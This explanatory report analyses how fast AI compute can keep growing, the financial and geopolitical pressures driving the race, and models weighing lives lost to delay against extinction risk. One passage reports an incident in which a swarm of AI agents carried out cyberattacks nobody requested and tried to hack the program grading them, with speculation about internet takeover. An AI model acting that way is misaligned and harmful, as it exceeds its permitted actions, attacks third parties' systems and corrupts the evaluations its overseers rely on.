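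Epoch AI names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also says that training runs that need more than a few gigawatts may be logistically impossible by 2030.

It is less clear than it was in 2025 that anyone will want a run that large. More than a year after Grok 4, no larger training run is publicly known, and Anthropic has reached the frontier with runs below 1e26 FLOP. Companies may prefer to use their compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference. The case for a 1e29 FLOP run is therefore stronger evidence that the industry could do one than that it will.

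### How longer lead times slow growth

Even willing investors may not be able to spend quickly enough. Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in stages, because the returns are too uncertain to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They will pay for a smaller expansion, wait for the resulting models to earn money, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer as the projects get bigger.

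| Main constraint | Developer's spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

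Epoch AI estimates from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

A delay of one year per tenfold increase can add up to five years because it carries over to every later round. Suppose a company expands 2.2-fold in each round and the first round takes a year. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each round takes four months longer than the one before. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 5.3 rounds, which would last 5.3 years at a constant pace but 9.3 years with the growing delays. The company would then reach $1 trillion in about 2035 instead of about 2030.

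The result depends heavily on how much delay each tenfold increase adds. Epoch AI considers it plausible that the delay is only four months, in which case the same calculation postpones the trillion-dollar cluster by little more than a year. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years.

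So far spending has grown faster than Epoch AI's model assumed. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, while the model started from 2.2x growth. One reason is that a leading developer doesn't have to wait for new data centers as long as it can take over existing capacity. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI.

Frontier labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

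Sustaining 4x growth would then require the whole industry to grow that fast. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach nearly $30 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers even a yearly doubling feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

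### What remains when spending levels off

Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy forever. Once that spending is a constant share of output, compute's yearly growth is limited to the growth in chip performance per dollar multiplied by the growth of the economy. Estimates of the growth in chip performance per dollar range from about 1.3x to 1.5x a year. The table assumes the economy grows by 3% a year.

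| Yearly gain in chip performance per dollar | Growth of compute | Time for a tenfold increase | Pace compared with 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.34x a year | 7.9 years | 18% |
| 1.4x | 1.44x a year | 6.3 years | 23% |
| 1.5x | 1.55x a year | 5.3 years | 27% |

When compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. Growth would therefore slow to roughly a fifth to a quarter of its present pace on a logarithmic scale.

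The change would take a few years, because chips bought during the boom would keep working while companies added more. Suppose purchases of compute had been growing 2.5x a year and spending then stayed flat, while compute per dollar kept improving 1.3x a year. If no chips wore out, the total stock of compute would grow 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third, and growth would then slow towards 1.3x a year.

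Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, applied similar reasoning to the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have at least 400,000 much faster ones in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in compute in four years, or 3.55x a year, while costs rose 2.35x a year. If this continued, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become far more useful by then.

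Between 2022 and 2028, the largest systems would grow about 2,000-fold. If funding then stayed flat, they would grow only through the 1.4x annual gain in performance per dollar, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. Nesov adds that the second increase would probably achieve less than the first because developers would already have used up the natural text.

Readers disputed the size of the slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader estimated growth from the supply side, expecting chip production to rise 1.3x a year and chips to improve 1.2x a year. At the combined rate of 1.56x a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

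The $140 billion system looks more affordable now than when Nesov wrote, because it would be about 7% of the data centre spending that Bank of America forecasts for 2028. But a few more years of spending growth would only postpone the slowdown.

### A forecast from revenue

Spending could keep growing if AI earned enough to pay for it. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used revenue to estimate when AI might be able to do all the work people can do remotely. He put the world's wages for such work at roughly $20 trillion a year and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level.

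If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially at its recent average rate, the estimate was seven to eight years. But since early 2023 the revenue had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and extending that linear trend gave centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. If the first doubling took a year, the seventh would take eight and a half. His median forecast for automating all remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

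His precedent was the internet boom. Internet companies' revenue grew from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. Over the next 25 years it doubled at most twice more, after adjusting for inflation.

Revenue has grown faster since then than in Erdil's middle path. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's AI sales had grown about 70% a year since their 2023 jump. At that rate, $100 billion in 2024 would become $20 trillion in about ten years. Erdil had also argued that AI revenue per chip was flat and might fall by the end of the decade. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, much faster than its supply of chips. This weakens his reason for expecting an early slowdown. But internet revenue also looked certain to keep growing in 1999, and one company's exceptional quarter is little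 evidence of what will happen over the next 20 years.

### Dependence on outside investors

AI capital spending now takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, so further growth depends increasingly on outside money. If share prices fall, a company that pays for data centres out of its profits can keep building, but one that borrows or sells shares has to offer investors better terms.

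The IEA expects the pace of data centre growth to depend on market sentiment and financing conditions. If investors held spending at $1 trillion a year from 2026, purchases in 2028 would be less than half Bank of America's forecast, and the slow growth in the table above would begin several years before 2030.

### "This decade or bust"

If compute is growing unusually fast now and must slow around 2030, advanced AI may be most likely to arrive in the next few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it was "this decade or bust". Much of the decade's growth comes from gains that developers can make only once, such as raising spending from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions.

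Suppose advanced AI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and each further power of ten is equally likely to be the one that suffices. The chance of reaching advanced AI in any year is then proportional to the number of powers of ten developers add that year. The table assumes that algorithms now improve 3x a year and that compute grows 1.44x a year once spending levels off.

| Period | Powers of ten per year | Total |
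|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030, compute growing 5x a year | 1.18 | 4.7 in 4 years |
| 2030–2050, algorithms still improving 3x a year | 0.64 | 12.7 in 20 years |
| 2030–2050, algorithms slowing as much as compute | 0.27 | 5.3 in 20 years |

A year during the boom is about two to four times as likely to bring success as a year after it, but in both versions the two decades after the boom add more powers of ten of compute in total than the boom does. The most likely single year is therefore in this decade, while "or bust" also requires believing that the necessary compute is close to what developers already have. Someone who expects it to lie within the next five powers of ten should put most of the probability before 2030 or soon after.

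A later rise in spending could also speed up compute growth again. If AI investment rose from about 1% of world output to 10% over a decade, compute would grow about 1.8x a year instead of 1.44x. A government could raise spending that much in a few years, but compute would still end up only ten times higher than without the increase. Fast growth would last only if AI made the economy larger. Erdil expects this to happen eventually, once AI has automated work across much of the economy, because the extra output would pay for more chips, factories and power plants.

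A new method might need no extra spending. Reasoning models brought large gains from 2024 without larger base models, and the end of a spending boom would not prevent another such discovery. If compute grew more slowly, researchers would run fewer new experiments than they otherwise would, as Epoch AI warns, but many more organisations could run large ones as computing gets cheaper. If performance per dollar improves 1.4x a year, Nesov's $140 billion system of 2028 would cost about $5 billion in 2038.

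## Why companies and states treat the growth as a matter of survival

The heads of the largest AI companies have mostly argued that it is more dangerous to slow spending on compute early than to keep increasing it, even though slowing early could save a company a great deal of money if spending eventually has to level off. In July 2024 an analyst asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether the industry might have overbuilt by the following year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, 2024). He reasoned that Google could use any surplus data centres elsewhere in its business.

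Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in September 2025, after committing at least $600 billion to American data centres and other infrastructure through 2028. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought an AI bubble was possible and said wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but considered it riskier to build too slowly and be unprepared when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, became possible. Two months later, according to CIOL, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that too little would do more harm. He added that the government should not rescue AI companies that fail.

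Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more cautious. In December 2025 he spoke of a "real dilemma" and suggested that some companies were taking on too much risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

### Why a developer finds it hard to stop

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave a simplified example of a developer's finances. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion training the next model and loses money overall. It could become profitable at once by cancelling that model. Patel objected that the profits would last about two months, because the company would no longer have the best model.

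The threat in this example comes from competitors, because if every developer slowed down equally, customers would have no better model to switch to. OpenAI has used its relative position to attract investors. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes a memo in which the company compared its 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic and said its lead was widening.

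Too little compute also limits what a developer can sell. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that such a company must restrict usage, make new customers wait or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere.

### Ordering compute before knowing the revenue

Data centres have long lead times, so a developer has to decide in 2026 how much compute it will have in 2028. Suppose it can contract for either $100 billion or $40 billion of compute a year and cannot cancel. It plans to use half for research and half to serve customers. Each dollar of compute used to serve customers can support three dollars of revenue, a ratio from another of Amodei's examples. In 2028 customers will want to spend either $150 billion or $50 billion.

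| | Strong demand: $150 billion | Weak demand: $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Invest: order $100 billion | Serves everyone and earns $50 billion | Loses $50 billion |
| Hold back: order $40 billion | Can sell only $60 billion and earns $20 billion | Serves everyone and earns $10 billion |

On that year's profit alone, the larger order has the better expected result if the chance of strong demand is above two-thirds. The smaller order makes money either way, so the table doesn't yet support the executives' claim.

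Their claim depends on what happens afterwards. A developer that turns away $90 billion of business during a boom may lose those customers for good, along with the money to train its next model. Call that lasting loss F. The larger order has a lasting cost too, because a developer that cannot cover a $50 billion loss goes bankrupt and forfeits its future profits. Call that B. With both in billions of dollars, the larger order is better when:

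chance of strong demand > (60 + B) / (90 + B + F)

| Lasting losses included | Chance of strong demand needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Falling behind costs $150 billion | 25% |
| Falling behind and bankruptcy each cost $150 billion | 54% |

Pichai's argument fits the middle row. A company with large profits from other products can survive a bad year, so it has more to fear from falling behind than from a bad year. The bottom row better describes a company that depends on AI revenue.

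Since Pichai spoke, Alphabet has also come to rely partly on outside money to keep building. Its quarterly capital spending rose from $13 billion in mid-2024 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), that was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. It is still very profitable and nowhere near bankruptcy.

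### How Anthropic has placed its bet

By December 2025, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years and was heading for $8 billion to $10 billion. Amodei did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025). In his interview with Patel, he calculated that two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to about $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic relied on that trend and ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, but revenue came to "only" $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth a year, revenue would be about $250 billion, a quarter of what the compute would cost.

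Amodei has said that Anthropic instead plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Demand then turned out to be strong. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of about $67 billion a year. Between May and October, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 with SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Having too little compute did cause problems, and Kim complains that Claude was often unavailable. But Anthropic still reached the frontier and bought more capacity later. This suggests that a shortfall isn't always fatal, though a company can't rely on a competitor having chips to spare.

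Anthropic has since committed to far more. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes compute as existential to the business. Press totals differ because they include different contracts. The most complete figure is in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10. It lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

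Anthropic's original filing included $630 billion of infrastructure deals, 70% of them non-cancellable by value, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By contrast, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company is trying to move businesses to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

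At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue over a year would fall just short of the first $70.7 billion of its existing commitments. Those commitments then average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so revenue would have to rise by about three-quarters just to cover them. If revenue stayed flat, the $131 billion it had on hand in October would cover the gap until about spring 2030. If revenue halved, the money would run out in late 2028. These rough estimates leave out wages and other costs, which would bring the dates forward, and the money from November's share sale, which would push them back.

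Anthropic could therefore survive a pause in growth for some years, but not a lasting loss of customers. Its recent results give it some room. Tully reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from about $0.69 at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could also resell unneeded compute, although in a general slump other developers would be trying to do the same.

### A choice that makes sense for each company and hurts them all

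Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $200 billion, and each developer's share of the market equals its share of their combined spending on compute. If both spend $20 billion, each takes half the market and earns $80 billion after paying for compute. If one raises its spending to $50 billion, it takes about 71% of the market and earns $93 billion, while the other's profit falls to $37 billion. The second developer does better by spending $50 billion too, and then both earn $50 billion. At that point neither can earn more by changing its spending alone, although both earn $30 billion less than they did at the start.

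The example assumes that extra compute doesn't enlarge the market. If the compute leads to AI that people will pay much more for, all the developers could gain, and their executives expect this. Amodei also expects competition to leave some profit. He compares AI to cloud computing, where three or four companies share the market because it is so expensive to enter, and he thinks AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do.

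But companies can also suffer from each other's mistakes. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* describes how chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI developers on condition that the developers spend the money on the investors' hardware or services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. If a large developer failed, suppliers that had invested in it could lose both a customer and their investment.

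A company that sees the trap may still be unable to escape it on its own. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research, and believes that most measures to slow frontier AI development have to apply to the whole industry. With those beliefs, Anthropic would keep buying compute even if it preferred that everyone buy less.

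### The case for a national lead in compute

Governments also fear falling behind, in their case because they could lose military and economic power. In September 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It described advanced compute as essential to those benefits and concluded that keeping it from adversaries was a matter of national security.

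Chinese leaders have long described AI as a field of international competition. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set the goal of making China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must become self-reliant in AI and master technologies such as advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

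In public, though, Chinese leaders put more weight on using AI than on building superintelligence first. Xi urged a focus on applications at the same meeting. That August, the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These public statements may reveal little about China's military plans.

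### How long a compute lead lasts

China gets less than 10% of new compute, but its developers need less, according to the chip analyst Dylan Patel, in another interview with Dwarkesh Patel. One reason they might need less is that a developer following the leader can use methods that have already worked. If two countries use equally good methods and their effective compute grows at the same rate, the time the smaller one needs to reach the leader's present level is:

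delay in years = ln(ratio of their compute) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

With effective compute growing 16x a year, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute is about ten months behind. If growth slowed to 4.3x a year, because spending had levelled off while algorithms still improved threefold, the same country would be 19 months behind. A national lead therefore depends on having more compute than the rival, and doesn't require both countries' compute to keep growing exponentially. Slower growth would make the lead last longer, although models would improve less each month.

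The delay would be longer if the leader kept its best methods secret, and shorter if the follower concentrated its chips in one laboratory while the leader's companies divided theirs. Even after the follower's models caught up in quality, it would have fewer chips to run them on. With a tenth of the compute, it could run only a tenth as many copies, which matters for any task that needs millions of AI workers.

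A short lead could still be decisive if AI accelerated its own development. *Situational Awareness*, by Aschenbrenner, argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could give a military advantage as overwhelming as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. The leader would have to pull away before its rival could copy or sabotage the work. It would also have to turn new software into usable weapons within that time, although factories and armies change more slowly than software.

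Even a revolutionary weapon does not automatically give its owner lasting control. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet in that time the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. America had few bombs and chose not to use them to stop the Soviet programme, so a larger advantage or a more ruthless government might have produced a different result.

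### Whether the frontier matters more than wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain economic power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it across the economy, more than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding attributes this to America's wider use of machines, helped by schools that trained many mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in several electronics industries, yet the United States got more out of computers because it adopted them more widely.

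If AI follows this pattern, a country with slightly worse models but many more competent users could gain more than the country with the best models. It would still need compute, because wide use requires a lot of inference, but it would also need user training, reliable electricity and companies willing to reorganise their work. In its own plan, the Trump administration accepted part of this argument by identifying slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck.

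Ding's cases are about economic growth over decades, but some kinds of power need much less diffusion. Britain's codebreaking staff of several thousand gave their side a large advantage in the Second World War, though hardly anyone else in the country knew about their machines. An intelligence agency could use an exceptional AI model to find flaws in an enemy's computer systems without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt it. The case for staying at the frontier is therefore stronger for cyber operations and intelligence than for economic strength.

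### Whether the race is itself the danger

Other critics accept that advanced AI could bring great power but conclude that racing for it is a mistake. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that differ in ability and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster is. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It can also grow when teams know more about everyone's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut precautions.

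Supporters of a national lead can use the same model. A team that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions and still win, which is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a large American lead. But his argument works only if the leader uses its advantage to improve safety and the rival doesn't respond by racing harder.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that the rival would do nothing. If superintelligence would give one state decisive power over all others, every other state has a strong reason to stop that state from building it, by force if necessary. The belief that motivates the race therefore also makes war more likely. Katzke and Futerman compare the situation to a problem of trust, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

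In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of attack to deter states from bidding for dominance. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, so a state that seemed close to a decisive lead would invite cyberattacks or even missile strikes. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It is less stable than nuclear deterrence in one respect, because rivals may disagree about which training run they have to stop, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable.

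## Whether humanity has more to lose from continuing or from slowing

Companies and governments keep adding compute because of competition. Whether this makes humanity better off depends on how many people would die because of a slowdown, and on how much a slowdown would change the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

### Lives that a delay would cost

About 63 million people died in 2025, or 173,000 a day, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2025), which uses United Nations projections. If advanced AI could cure the diseases that kill most of them, every year without it would mean deaths that it could have prevented.

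Anthropic's chief executive, who trained as a biologist, thinks AI could greatly speed up medical progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. One example is CRISPR gene editing. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that such discoveries are limited mostly by ingenuity. He expects millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel laureates to make them at least ten times as often, which would bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten years. He doubts that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one, because cells take time to grow and human trials can last for years.

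A one-year delay would push this whole process back by a year, so even if the cures arrived gradually, it would eventually lead to as many extra deaths as the cures would prevent in a year at full effect. That is about 63 million deaths if AI ended all death and 32 million if it prevented half. These figures probably overestimate the deaths that slower growth in compute would cause, because researchers would still have existing models, and better models save less time where clinical trials set the pace.

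### Other catastrophes and the danger of stagnation

Advanced AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that it could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Humanity faces these dangers whether or not anyone builds better AI, so delaying it also carries risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that such dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year. The risk is about 1% over ten years, but 63% over a thousand. A civilisation that stopped advancing after it became able to destroy itself, but before it could protect itself, would probably not last.

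Aschenbrenner made an economic version of this argument in a 2020 paper. As *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) describes it, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing them. Faster growth could then improve the odds of long-term survival by getting humanity through this period sooner, even if it raised the risk for a while.

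Whether humanity has more to lose from continuing or from slowing depends on whether the danger comes with each passing year or with each new technology. Getting through a dangerous period twice as fast halves the exposure to a yearly risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk from building a particular technology, and may increase it by leaving less time to prepare. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs a yearly background risk against the risk from superintelligence. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of surviving superintelligence by a larger proportion than the background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk is about 10%, a year's delay would only have to lower the AI risk by 0.09 percentage points. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

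### Dangers that grow with capability

One argument for slowing is that developers cannot yet reliably control what their systems try to do, and a more capable system with the same flaws can do more damage. Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* a swarm of AI agents that carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

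People could also use a capable model to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The benefits and dangers are hard to separate, because AI that can transform medicine will probably also be able to do great harm. Jones points out that AI is most likely to pose an existential risk in the same circumstances where it could greatly raise living standards.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it down.

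He did not always think so. In 2023, he writes, slowing down to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that matters. Today's models can show it, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years. Both expect more time to reduce the risk meaningfully, but they disagree about how much is enough.

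### If future generations count

Bostrom (2003) argues for caution in *Astronomical Waste*, but the paper also contains one of the largest estimates of how much humanity could lose by delaying. He calculated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10^23 people at once, with ten billion around each of its roughly 10^13 stars. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling these stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

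But extinction would lose all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses only a small part of the time available. If the settled future lasted one billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it. One percentage point of extinction risk would lose an expected 1%, or ten million years. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

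How much a delay must lower extinction risk to be worthwhile depends heavily on how much one discounts the future. If someone values each year's welfare 1% less than the previous year's, simply because it comes later, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value. It then has to lower extinction risk by about one percentage point. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it has to lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point.

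Even without discounting, faster progress is not obviously good for future generations. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines all progress happening a year earlier. If humanity's end has a fixed date, set by a cosmic event for example, people gain an extra year at the most advanced stage of civilisation. If faster progress also brings the end a year closer, they gain no time at that stage and only skip a year along the way. Ord thinks we know too little about which is true to rely on the usual case for speeding up progress. He suggests learning more about how progress affects extinction, or else trying to change which kinds of progress come first.

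### The break-even point for people alive today

Speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, which counts people who exist but not people who might never be born. In 2003 Bostrom noted that someone with this view would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction.

With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 63 million deaths a year is 0.77%. Suppose that advanced AI will either end all death or kill everyone. If developers launch it now, a person alive today survives with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of extinction. If they wait a year and the risk falls to p′, the person must survive both the year and the launch, which has a probability of (1 − 0.0077) × (1 − p′). Waiting is better when:

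p − p′ > 0.0077 × (1 − p′)

For a year's delay to save more people than it loses, it must lower the remaining risk by about 0.77 percentage points if that risk is small, or 0.62 points if it is 20%. The threshold falls as the risk rises because people who die during the wait had less chance of being saved anyway. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, should therefore prefer to wait. If they thought the risk was 0.5%, they should not wait, because even eliminating it would save fewer people than would die during the wait.

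The assumption that AI would end all death is generous. If AI instead added 20 years to the average of 40 that people have left, someone who died waiting for it would miss 20 years, while extinction would cause everyone to lose 60. The break-even point would then fall to about 0.26 points. The break-even point rises if AI also makes life better, especially for people who discount the future more heavily. If AI ended death and made life twice as good, and people discounted the future by 3% a year, it would be about 2.3 points.

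Individuals differ widely from these averages. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so even a tiny reduction in AI risk makes a year's delay worthwhile. At 80 the chance is around 5%. Bostrom concludes that, from self-interest alone, people who are old, ill or poor should generally want advanced AI sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

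### How long to wait

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that successful AI would give them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's death rate forever. On these assumptions, launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching if the risk of extinction is below 97%. If successful AI would give them only 60 years, the risk must be below 33%.

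These limits only compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, and gives the best delay as:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI. If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. An initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, to 18%, then 16.2%, gives a delay of only eight months.

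But this result depends on Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times today's 0.77%. He chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life. Most people die old, so far fewer of those alive today would die during a short delay than his rate implies. The table compares his results with those from the same formula at a death rate of 1%, which is above today's rate to allow for the population growing older during the wait.

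| Initial risk | Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay, 2.5% die each year | Best delay, 1% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 7.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 17 years |

In the third row, with the more realistic death rate, the short pause lengthens to most of a decade, and the risk at launch falls from nearly 19% to 8%. Bostrom's finding that long delays are rarely worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on this simplification.

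His other assumptions matter too. The next table uses results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, all with the 2.5% death rate. Each column adds one assumption to those in the column before it.

| Initial risk and yearly reduction | Basic model | Future discounted by 3% a year | Life after AI twice as good | Extra years of life worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
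| 50%, falling by 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

In the second column, discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries that AI might add much more than the value of the years people could lose soon. If life after AI is much better, discounting can instead favour going ahead, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

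Safety research may also bring smaller gains the longer it goes on. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of human-level work, when they can run tests on that system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. An initial risk of 20% would fall to 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% a year later. The following year would reduce it by only about half a percentage point, too little to make up for the deaths during the wait even at today's death rate. Bostrom finds that the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

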